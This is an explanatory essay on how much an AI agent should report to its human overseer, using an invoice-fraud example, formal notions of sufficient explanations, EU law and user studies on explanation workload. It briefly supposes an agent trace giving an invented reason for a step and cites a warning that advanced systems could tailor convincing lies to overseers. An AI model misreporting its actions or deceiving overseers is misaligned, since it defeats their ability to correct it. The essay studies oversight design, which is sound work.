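# How Much an AI System Should Report to Its Human Overseer, and What Interpretability Costs in Accuracy

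## Overseers, reports and the two trade-offs

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors what the system does and can correct or stop it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, include in it the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour, and note that the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Oversight works only if the person knows something about what the system did and why. Learning this takes time, because someone has to read what the system displays. Some high-performing systems also reach their decisions in ways that nobody can follow, so a company that insists on a system its staff can follow may have to accept lower accuracy.

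Both costs are discussed under the term "transparency". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working alongside AI in military settings, finds at least five different meanings of the word. An example makes the costs easier to tell apart.

### An agent that pays invoices

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, often many in a row. The term has no settled definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges this and defines an agent, for practical purposes, as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* emphasizes self-direction instead. Unlike a script that follows fixed steps, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until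 it finishes or needs a person. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add that an agent includes an interface to the outside world and a set of permissions as well as its underlying model, and that a weak model can hold broad credentials.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and a finance manager oversees it. The agent takes eight steps for each invoice: it opens the email, reads the invoice, looks up the purchase order, compares the amounts, opens the supplier's record, picks an account code, schedules the payment and files the paperwork. One day there are 40 invoices, which would normally take 320 steps. Invoice 27 arrives with a note from a fraudster saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent takes an extra step to update the bank details, then schedules a payment of £18,400 to the new account.

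If the agent reports nothing, the manager can check only the company's bank balance, which falls by about as much as she expected. She learns of the fraud weeks later, when the real supplier rings about an unpaid bill. Even on a day without fraud, she would have no grounds for confidence in any of the 40 payments unless she opened the inbox and redid the work.

If the agent reports every step, the manager receives 321 entries. At ten seconds each, they take about 53 minutes to read, although the company gave the agent the job to save her time. The entry that matters is number 214, "bank details updated", which appears between entries for opening a supplier's record and choosing an account code. To catch the fraud, she must notice that entry, connect it with an email five entries earlier, and question who sent the email. After a week or two, she will probably just scroll to the bottom. Asking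 her permission at each step would work no better. Anthropic observes that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts, which is known as approval fatigue.

A single line would have helped her more than either, provided it reached her before the money left. It would have said that supplier 27's bank details were changed that day because of an email, that nobody had phoned the supplier, and that £18,400 would go out at five o'clock. That line is easy to write with hindsight, but on the day something had to pick entry 214 out of 321, and the agent presumably would not have scheduled the payment if it had recognised the email as suspicious. Selecting what to report is therefore part of the difficulty, because the agent may be least able to flag the errors it has failed to notice.

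### The overseer and the report

The overseer is the person who must judge the system's actions or outputs and can approve, correct or stop them. With agents, the overseer is often also the user, a double role that Mitchell and colleagues point out. The finance manager, for example, wants the invoices paid by five, but she is also supposed to question whether the agent is paying them correctly.

The report is everything the system shows the overseer: explanations, alerts, approval requests, summaries and the action trace, which is the step-by-step record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" more broadly, to include the planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries, references and screenshots. The paper describes the design problem as finding a level of detail that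 informs people without overwhelming them.

A complete record is not always a usable report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of AI safety researchers, companies and government bodies, separates auditability from legibility. An agent is auditable if someone can reconstruct its actions, and legible if people can understand them. The 321 entries make the invoice agent auditable. An investigator with a free afternoon could use them to work out exactly how the money went astray, but they are nearly useless to a manager with ten minutes before a meeting.

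Those ten minutes matter because of workload, the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has available. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) takes this definition from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. The workload of a report therefore depends on who reads it and when. The manager may read a page comfortably on a quiet day but find it too much at the end of the financial year, and a new colleague may struggle with it on any day.

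What she should get from her reading is situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divided it into three levels, and the invoice story has something at each of them:

- Perception: the manager sees that a supplier's bank details changed.
- Comprehension: she grasps that the change rests on one unverified email, and that fraudsters work this way.
- Projection: she foresees that £18,400 will leave at five o'clock and may not come back.

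IEEE's overview *Situational Awareness* explains that each level depends on the ones below it. The full trace gives the manager the raw data for perception, but for every invoice at once, and she has to work out the other two levels herself. If the report says only "40 invoices paid", she can't start on the problem.

The National Academies distinguish display transparency, a real-time view of what a system is doing, from explainability, a retrospective account of the reasons for an action or recommendation. An alert at half past four is display transparency, while an account the next morning of why the agent accepted the email is an explanation. The explanation cannot recover the money, but it can help the manager understand how the agent works and when it is easily deceived. The committee thinks people deciding under time pressure will rely mainly on the real-time display, and explanations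 will mostly help them do better next time.

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, as the manager does if she lets payment 27 through. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates overreliance, which is a matter of conduct, from trust. The manager may thoroughly distrust the agent and still approve the payment because the workday is nearly over. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting a correct output, for example by holding back a dozen honest invoices because one looked odd. Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (2024) sets the standard of accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

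Counting how often the overseer agrees with the system does not measure this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that people who accept every suggestion from an accurate system will perform well while merely complying. If 39 of the 40 payments are correct, a manager who approves them all without looking is right 97.5% of the time. She has not told a good payment from a bad one, and the error she missed cost £18,400.

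### Models people can follow and explanations added afterwards

After the fraud, the company adds a check that decides whether to pay each invoice or hold it for the manager. The company has two options for the check. The first is a short list of rules that holds an invoice if the supplier's bank details changed in the last 30 days, if the amount exceeds the purchase order by more than 5%, or if the supplier is new, and otherwise pays it. The second is a statistical model, trained on years of past invoices, that combines several hundred features of each invoice into a score.

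The rule list is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow its decision procedure. The manager can apply the rules to any invoice with a pencil and get the same answer. She can't do that with the trained model, which is why people call it a black box. The company can still add a post-hoc explanation, which other software produces after the decision, such as "held mainly because of the sender's address". That explanation may be helpful, but it may also misdescribe how the model used its several hundred features. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes between how a model works and what else we can learn from it, but cautions that the division is not absolute.

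In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when much is at stake, developers should design models that are interpretable from the start rather than try to explain black boxes. She thinks explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

An interpretable model can still be a burden to read. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, worked from explicit rules and could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion. The National Academies credit such explanations with improving trust and insight, but they also say AI explanations tend to turn into what some researchers call soliloquies, long recitations of the whole reasoning process that contain more than the listener wanted. The manager could inspect every rule in a list of 600 invoice rules, but would be no more likely to get through it than through the 321 entries.

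### Two trade-offs

The reporting trade-off is between how much information a report contains and the overseer's limited attention. The report doesn't change the system's decision, only the overseer's chance of overruling it. For example, the agent has already decided to pay invoice 27 when the manager reads about it, whether she gets one line or 321. Sanneman and colleagues write that a person given too much information may process only part of it or none, while a person given too little cannot do the task. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) finds the same tension in work on agents, where greater visibility and more frequent intervention can improve oversight but require more mental effort and interaction.

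Length only crudely measures the trade-off between information and the manager's time. The single line about supplier 27 is both shorter and more informative than the trace, so she loses nothing by reading the line instead. The trade-off begins once someone has removed the entries that nobody needs, because each further item is then useful to her but also takes time to read.

The accuracy trade-off is between how understandable the decision procedure is and how accurate it is, and changing the procedure may change the decision itself. Suppose invoice 31 bills for a delivery that the company already paid for in March, but with a new number and a slightly different amount. If the agent uses the rule list, it pays the invoice because no rule covers duplicates. If it uses the trained model, which has learned the pattern from old cases, it holds the invoice. Better reporting can't close this gap,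 because even a perfect account of the rule list would only explain why the company paid twice.

The company could add rules for duplicates, for suppliers who split a large bill into small ones, and for invoices that arrive just before a holiday. Each rule would make the check a little more accurate but the list a little harder to follow. The conflict can arise this way, but it may not arise in every case, and it may be small where it does. Mitchell and colleagues recall that techniques which made predictions more accurate also made systems harder to explain. Rudin, by contrast, gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision in which interpretable models could potentially replace black boxes. A company would need to measure how much accuracy it gives up on its particular task.

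People most easily confuse the two trade-offs when dealing with post-hoc explanations. Attaching such an explanation to the trained model makes the system look more understandable, but it adds to the report without changing how the system makes decisions, so it falls under the reporting trade-off. Replacing the trained model with the rule list does change how the system makes decisions, so it falls under the accuracy trade-off.

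Both trade-offs should be judged by joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right once the overseer has accepted or overruled the system. A longer report is worth the manager's time if it leads her to stop more bad payments without stopping good ones. A rule list that makes more errors than the trained model may still be the better choice if she can spot and correct them. The trained model's advantage may disappear if she keeps releasing correctly held invoices because nobody can tell her why the model held them. The choice of model also affects how long a report takes to read. Under the rule list, "Held: bank details changed nine days ago" is a complete account of a decision and takes two seconds to read.

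### Why longer runs make the problem harder

Overseers of older systems usually judged one output, such as a prediction or a risk score. An agent's run gives them much more to judge. Mitchell and colleagues list its written reasoning, its plans, the tools it selects, the inputs it passes to them, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces, all of which arrive faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

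The invoice agent's 321 steps are within the range of recorded runs. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests how well AI judges assess agents that operate desktop computers, uses runs with a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358. *WeaveBench* (2026) instead counts tool calls, the requests an agent sends to other programs. Across the best runs on each of its 114 tasks, the median was 76 calls and the maximum was 471. Test designers chose these tasks to be long, so everyday runs may well be shorter.

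*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people cannot approve each action at such lengths. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which the deployer sets according to the risk and reversibility of the action. Anthropic likewise holds that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

A trace's length is also a poor guide to how much there is to oversee. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a long trace may consist largely of retries. In the paper's running example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything in the outside world: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

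## What makes an explanation sufficient

Whether a report contains enough depends on its purpose, so length alone doesn't show whether it is sufficient. A logician asks whether the stated facts guarantee the system's output, while a psychologist asks whether the reader comes away with a correct picture of how the system works. The finance manager needs enough to decide whether to release a payment. A court asks whether someone disadvantaged by an automated decision can contest it. An explanation that is sufficient in one sense (logical, cognitive, decisional or legal) may therefore be insufficient in another.

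### Logical sufficiency

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income is high and the applicant either has never defaulted or has a guarantor. Write $I$ for high income, $N$ for no default and $G$ for a guarantor. The rule is then

$$f = I \wedge (N \vee G)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Ana has all three, so the bank approves her loan.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define a sufficient reason as a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision whatever else is true of her, and that no longer guarantees it if any fact is removed. Logicians call a minimal combination of conditions that guarantees the decision a prime implicant of the rule. A sufficient reason is a prime implicant that is true of the applicant. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) gives "abductive explanation" as another name for a sufficient reason.

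To find Ana's sufficient reasons, fix some of her facts, let the others take every possible value, and count how often the bank still approves:

| Facts held fixed | Combinations of the other facts | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| High income | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| No default | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Guarantor | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| No default, guarantor | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| High income, no default | 2 | 2 | 1 |
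| High income, guarantor | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Ana's approval has two sufficient reasons: high income with no default, and high income with a guarantor. All three facts together also guarantee approval, but they are not minimal, because either "no default" or "guarantor" can be dropped and the remaining two facts still guarantee it.

The bank's software can find one of these reasons with a simple procedure: it starts with all of Ana's facts and drops each one in turn if the rest still guarantee the decision. If it tries dropping the guarantor first, the explanation cites her income and clean record. Starting with the clean record instead would leave her income and guarantor. Both explanations are true, and only the order of the search determines which one Ana gets.

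Darwiche and Hirth avoid this arbitrariness with the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". Ana's complete reason is "high income, and either no default or a guarantor". They reserve the word "because" for decisions with only one sufficient reason, so the bank could not strictly say that it approved Ana because of her income and clean record. High income is necessary because it appears in both of her sufficient reasons, and the bank would refuse her if that fact alone changed. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) extends necessity to alternatives, so "no default or a guarantor" is also a necessary reason for Ana's approval, although neither half is necessary by itself.

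An overseer can use sufficient reasons to catch false explanations. Darwiche and Hirth prove that two applicants who share a sufficient reason must get the same decision. If a bank says that high income and a clean record were sufficient to approve Ana, then refuses Ben, who has both, its explanation for Ana was wrong.

#### Settling for a high probability

A guarantee is often more than people need. If the other two facts are independent coin flips, "high income" alone suffices for Ana's approval with probability

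$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

because the bank refuses a high earner only if she has both defaulted and failed to find a guarantor. The probabilistic version of a sufficient reason requires the output to stay the same with at least some chosen probability, say 95%, when the remaining facts vary at random.

Anchors are rules of this kind. Software finds them by generating many variations on a case and checking how often the model's output stays the same. Darwiche and Hirth view the Anchor system as approximating sufficient reasons. An approximation is optimistic if it leaves out part of a sufficient reason, as "high income" does, and pessimistic if it adds unnecessary facts, as the list of all three does.

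The probability depends on the population as well as the rule. If 90% of applicants have never defaulted and half have a guarantor, and the two are independent, "high income" is sufficient with probability 95%. If only 20% have never defaulted and 10% have a guarantor, the probability falls to 28%. A bank that calls an explanation "95% sufficient" therefore has to say which applicants the figure applies to.

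Knowing which combinations of feature values can occur may shorten a reason. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) builds this knowledge into the definition of a sufficient reason. For example, if the bank never considers past defaulters without a guarantor, high income is enough for approval for every applicant it considers.

In the strict version, adding a true fact never weakens the guarantee, but this convenient property is also lost once probabilities are used. Carl has a high income, a past default and a guarantor. If each unstated fact is equally likely to be true or false, "high income" suffices for his approval with probability 3/4, but "high income and a past default" suffices with probability only 1/2, because approval then depends on the guarantor. The more detailed explanation is worse by this measure, so a procedure that drops facts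 one at a time can stop too early.

#### How hard the sets are to find

Checking that a set of facts is sufficient means showing that no combination of the remaining facts changes the output. Thirty remaining yes/no facts have over a billion combinations. With a decision tree, it is enough to follow every branch that fits the known facts and see whether they all end in the same answer. For an arbitrary Boolean function, the check is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding the smallest sufficient set also requires searching over many sets. The probabilistic version requires counting the combinations that preserve the output, while the strict version only requires showing that none changes it.

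Some classifiers allow faster methods. Darwiche and Hirth convert a classifier into an equivalent logical circuit whose form lets them compute reasons efficiently. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) considers complete reasons written in monotone CNF, a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "high income" and "either no default or a guarantor". An existing algorithm can then list the sufficient reasons in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

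A fast algorithm doesn't reduce the number of sufficient reasons, though. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes that one decision can have exponentially many, which makes listing them impractical. Suppose a bank gives one point for each of 100 favourable features and approves anyone with at least 51 points. An applicant with 60 points has about 14.8 billion sufficient reasons, one for each way of choosing 51 of her 60 favourable features. Each reason contains 51 facts, and *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* acknowledges the general criticism that such reasons can become too large to comprehend.

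#### A perfect reason for a mistake

Even a short, exact reason may not help an overseer. The invoice company's rule list pays invoice 31, which bills again for a delivery the company paid for in March. The payment has one sufficient reason: the supplier's bank details have not changed recently, the amount is within 5% of the purchase order, and the supplier is not new. Those facts guarantee payment, and Darwiche and Hirth would say the invoice is paid "because" of them. The manager can read all three in a few seconds, agree with them, and still let the company pay for the same delivery twice.

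She needs the fact that the delivery was the March one, which the rule list doesn't use. A sufficient reason contains only facts the classifier uses, in the form it received them. It therefore can't reveal an error in a fact the classifier doesn't use, and it will repeat a wrong entry in the bank's records just as it would a correct one.

### Cognitive sufficiency

An explanation is cognitively sufficient if it gives the reader a correct mental model, a picture of the system good enough to predict what it will do in new cases. This depends on the explanation's soundness, which is how accurately it describes what the system did, and its completeness, which is how much of what the system did it covers. Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied these two properties separately in an experiment.

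"Ana's high income counted in her favour" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out her default record and guarantor. "The bank considered her income, default record, guarantor and postcode" includes every fact the bank used, but it is less sound because the bank doesn't use postcodes. With agents, completeness can make unsoundness harder to notice. If a trace listed all 321 steps of the invoice run but gave an invented reason for step 214, the manager might be less inclined to doubt that reason because the trace was so thorough.

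Readers usually can't compare an explanation with the system it describes, so they must judge completeness from the explanation itself. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani tested what makes an explanation feel complete. In two experiments with about 50 people each, participants rated explanations of imaginary things, such as a factory device, from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). Some explanations formed a chain, in which A causes B and B causes C. Others gave two separate causes of one event, or one cause with two effects.

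Participants found chains more complete. In the preregistered second experiment, chains averaged 3.26, against 2.83 for two causes and 2.64 for two effects. In the first experiment, a chain with two links scored 3.56, while a single link, "A causes C", scored 2.71. The researchers assigned the events to positions at random, and participants knew nothing about Zindos beforehand, so the explanation's structure probably caused the difference.

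These differences are modest on a five-point scale, but they suggest a problem for reports. An agent might report, "The email gave new bank details, so the agent updated the record, so the payment went to the new account." This tidy chain may feel complete to the manager even though it leaves out that nobody phoned the supplier.

A harder case for the cognitive standard is an explanation that is true and easy to understand but still leaves people with false beliefs. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) studied this with 200 online participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They explained two simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Anyone can inspect how these models work, so none of the explanations misrepresented its model. Participants saw four kinds of explanation: the model's structure, a picture of how the model divides up the possible inputs, a ranking of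 features by importance, and a counterfactual, which describes a change to the input that would change the output. For each kind, participants judged one statement about information the explanation contained and one about information it did not provide.

Participants understood the rankings and pictures best, but also most often read things into them that were not there. They found counterfactuals and model structures harder to understand but over-interpreted them less. People who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

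A bank that never lends to anyone without a high income refuses Dora, whose income is high, because she has a past default and no guarantor. It tells her, correctly, that it would have approved her loan if she had had a guarantor. Because this explanation doesn't mention income, she might conclude that the bank cares more about guarantors than about income, and give bad advice to a friend with a guarantor and a low income.

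Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limitations explicitly. That would help Dora, but it makes the explanation longer, and a designer can't list every false conclusion someone might draw. Readers' answers to questions about new cases are probably a better test of cognitive sufficiency than whether they feel they have understood.

### Decisional sufficiency

A report is decisionally sufficient if revealing everything else would not change the overseer's best action. For payment 27, the manager can release the money or hold it and phone the supplier. The one-line warning about supplier 27's unverified bank details is enough for her to hold it, because nothing in the other 320 entries would justify sending the money before someone has checked the account. When withheld information could change the best action, its value can be calculated from how likely the change is and how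 much better the new action would be.

This definition resembles the logical one, except that the overseer's action must stay fixed instead of the system's output, so the report may need facts that the system never used. For example, the rule list did not use "This delivery may be the one we paid for in March" to decide on invoice 31, but that information determines what the manager should do.

The standard also depends on what she can do and what her goals are. If she can freeze every payment to a supplier whose details the agent changed that month, the line about supplier 27 is no longer enough, because she needs to know whether the agent changed any other suppliers' details. A manager who only wants to stop bad payments needs less information than one who also wants to find out who is defrauding the company.

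Taken literally, the definition allows absurdly short reports. The word "hold" would be sufficient for payment 27, and "pay" for an honest invoice. If the word is wrong, the report is insufficient because the withheld facts would change the manager's best action, but she cannot tell this from the word alone. Whoever selects the information has to know the withheld facts and recognise what they would mean to her, which the invoice agent apparently failed to do.

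A report that is ideal for the manager can be nearly useless to an auditor. An auditor might want to find out, six months later, how often the agent changes bank details without verification. The line that saved £18,400 describes only one case, so the auditor needs the full traces from many days, including days when nothing went wrong.

*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* describes Robin, an applicant whom a classifier admits for five sufficient reasons. Three of the reasons include a protected feature, meaning one that should not influence decisions, and two do not. The decision on Robin is not biased, because she would be admitted even without the protected feature. But the three reasons that include it prove that the classifier makes a biased decision about some other possible applicant. An admissions officer who only has to confirm Robin's place can stop after reading one reason that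 omits the protected feature, but an auditor checking the classifier for discrimination would miss the proof of bias if shown only that reason.

### Legal sufficiency

European law treats people affected by a decision differently from the people who oversee the system. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles someone subject to a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 12(1) requires the organisation to give this information in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, in plain language.

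#### The credit score in Dun & Bradstreet

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how much this information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The assessment behind the refusal had apparently indicated the opposite.

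CK went to a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year, so CK could check whether its account was accurate.

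The Court of Justice examined the wording, context and purpose of the right. An explanation has to let the person express a view on the decision and contest it, which she cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from this duty.

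The words "actually applied" make soundness part of the legal test. Dun & Bradstreet's account was short and easy to read, but it did not explain the assessment that had lost CK her contract. The Court held that her right would cover an explanation of the difference between the two results. It did not require a complete explanation, and even a complete one may fail if the person can't follow it.

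The Court also suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual as sufficient, meaning information on how far different personal data would have changed the result. For Dora, the bank could say that it had looked at her income, her default and her lack of a guarantor, and that a guarantor would have changed the outcome. She could then act on this information or dispute it. Xuan and colleagues' results are a reason for some caution. Their participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature rankings, though they were not contesting decisions about their own lives.

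A short explanation is also difficult for the recipient to verify. The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless if companies could give false information without anyone finding out. Under the Court of Justice's partial remedy, a company that claims information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The person receives an explanation she can understand, and someone with more time and expertise can examine the material behind it.

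Companies can't necessarily avoid these duties by having one produce the score and another make the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make or end a contract.

#### Duties towards overseers in the AI Act

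The AI Act has separate provisions for deployers, the organisations that use a system, and for the individuals who oversee it. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy, known limitations, risks and oversight measures. The instructions must be concise and complete, but the article has no rule for cases where these requirements conflict.

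Article 14 is closer to decisional sufficiency. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A provider can give overseers a lot of information without meeting this standard.

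The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86* gives affected people their own right to ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, it covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output as well as fully automated ones.

| Provision | Whom it serves | What they must get | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|
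| GDPR, Articles 12 and 15(1)(h) | People subject to automated decisions | An intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | Enough transparency to interpret and use the output, plus instructions | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers | The means to understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Same as Article 13 |
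| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, on the wording of Article 113 |

Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including credit scoring of individuals, and Annex I covers regulated products that contain AI. The dates for Articles 13 and 14 come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects a postponement in July 2026. As of October 2026, the Act's duties towards overseers of high-risk systems are therefore not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late arrival of technical standards and national enforcement arrangements as part of the reason for its changes.

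The timing of Article 86 is less clear. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX and keeps the general date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and legislators also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

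People also disagree about how much Article 86 will add. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to explanation, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that it will remain secondary to the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, is more hopeful. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) maintains that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively, much as the Court of Justice held for the GDPR.

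### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

The Court assumes that a company can explain even a complex decision accurately and intelligibly. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for some decisions by advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. His claim applies especially to superintelligent systems acting in new and unrestricted settings. A copy of the whole system might count as a completely accurate explanation, but nobody could understand it. He accepts that people can understand simple systems, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe.

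His example is a neural network that assesses mortgage applications using 100 features of each applicant. An explanation with every feature and weight would not be very useful. An explanation with the two most important features would be readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. The general argument goes as follows:

1. A decision follows entirely from the system's input and its code or model.
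2. A useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model, or it is merely a copy.
3. An accurate explanation must keep all the information relevant to the decision.
4. An explanation that is both useful and accurate is therefore a lossless compression of the model and its input: it is shorter, but nothing relevant is missing.
5. Some data can't be compressed without loss. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ binary digits but only $2^n - 1$ shorter strings, so no method can give each of them its own shorter code.
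6. For some decisions, then, every accurate explanation is at least as large as the model and input together.
7. Human memory, attention and intelligence are limited, so nobody can fully understand an explanation of that size for a sufficiently complex system.

One solution Yampolskiy considers is to have the system make only decisions it can explain. He objects that it would then sometimes have to pass over the best decision. This is an extreme form of the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

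The mathematics in step 5 is correct, but it proves only that some strings are incompressible. A trained model has structure that a random string lacks, so a further argument is needed to show that the decisions people care about are incompressible.

Step 3 is weaker, because whether information is relevant depends on the question. Suppose Ana asks which of her characteristics were enough to guarantee the loan. "High income and no default" is a completely accurate answer. It omits her guarantor and most of the bank's rule, so nobody could reconstruct the rule from it, but she did not ask for the rule. The answer also avoids the problem in the mortgage example, where a list of the two most important features left open whether the other 98 could have changed the decision. A sufficient reason rules that out.

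Sufficient reasons can still be very long. At the bank that awards up to 100 points, listing the facts that guaranteed an applicant's approval takes 51 facts. Asking whether she would still have got the loan with one point fewer gets a one-word answer, yes, which is just as accurate. "She scored 60 and needed 51" explains the whole decision in six words. A neural network with 100 features that interact in complicated ways may have no such summary, but some questions about it will still have short answers.

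Philosophers have made similar points about explanation in general. Korman and Khemlani cite Carl Hempel, who thought the idea of a complete explanation was self-defeating because anything we explain may have infinitely many aspects. They also cite Nicholas Rescher, who argued that we should not equate an adequate explanation with a complete one, because human intellect is finite. Yampolskiy grants that how useful an explanation is depends on who is trying to understand it. If no explanation of anything is complete, it is less alarming that AI systems fail to give complete explanations.

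This reply answers only part of the argument. Sometimes the overseer needs to know whether the decision is right. Yampolskiy thinks an ideal explanation would prove that it is, as when a chess program shows that sacrificing its queen leads to checkmate in 12 moves. Proofs can be arbitrarily long, and some may be too long for any person to check. A narrower question might have a comprehensible answer, but that answer wouldn't establish whether the decision is right.

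She also has to know which question to ask. The finance manager would have uncovered the fraud by asking who requested the new bank details, but only someone who already suspected something would think to ask that. A short answer may also be false. Yampolskiy warns that advanced systems could tailor convincing lies to the people they address. CK's case did not require such sophistication. She received a simple explanation and a good score, and learned that something was wrong only because the operator had refused her a €10 contract.

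## What reading a report costs the overseer

An overseer who doesn't know which question to ask may want to see everything. Reading it all takes time and mental effort, and some of it may confuse her. Researchers have measured these effects by lengthening or rearranging explanations and recording how quickly and accurately people could use them.

### Extra lines and new concepts

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) had people check an imaginary AI system's advice against the rules it supposedly followed. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 452. They excluded most of the others for getting practice questions wrong. The system recommended meals for aliens in half of the experiments and medicines in the other half. The researchers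 chose aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about food or illness.

Each participant saw an alien's situation, a list of rules and a recommendation, and had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules. One rule might define "windy" as any time the alien coughs or checks the news, and another might recommend fruit and grains on windy weekends. If the alien coughs on a Saturday, a recommendation of apples and rice follows from the rules.

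The lists had 2, 6 or 10 lines. The researchers also varied how many items each rule's outcome contained, how many new concepts like "windy" the list introduced, and how often the same condition recurred. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran similar experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They added two tasks in which people had to predict the system's recommendation and work out whether a change in the alien's situation would alter the answer. They kept 367 of the 900 people they recruited.

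The table gives the estimated change in seconds per correct answer:

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues, meals | Narayanan and colleagues, medicines | Lage and colleagues, meals | Lage and colleagues, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in each outcome | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
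| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Writing a concept out each time instead of naming it | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

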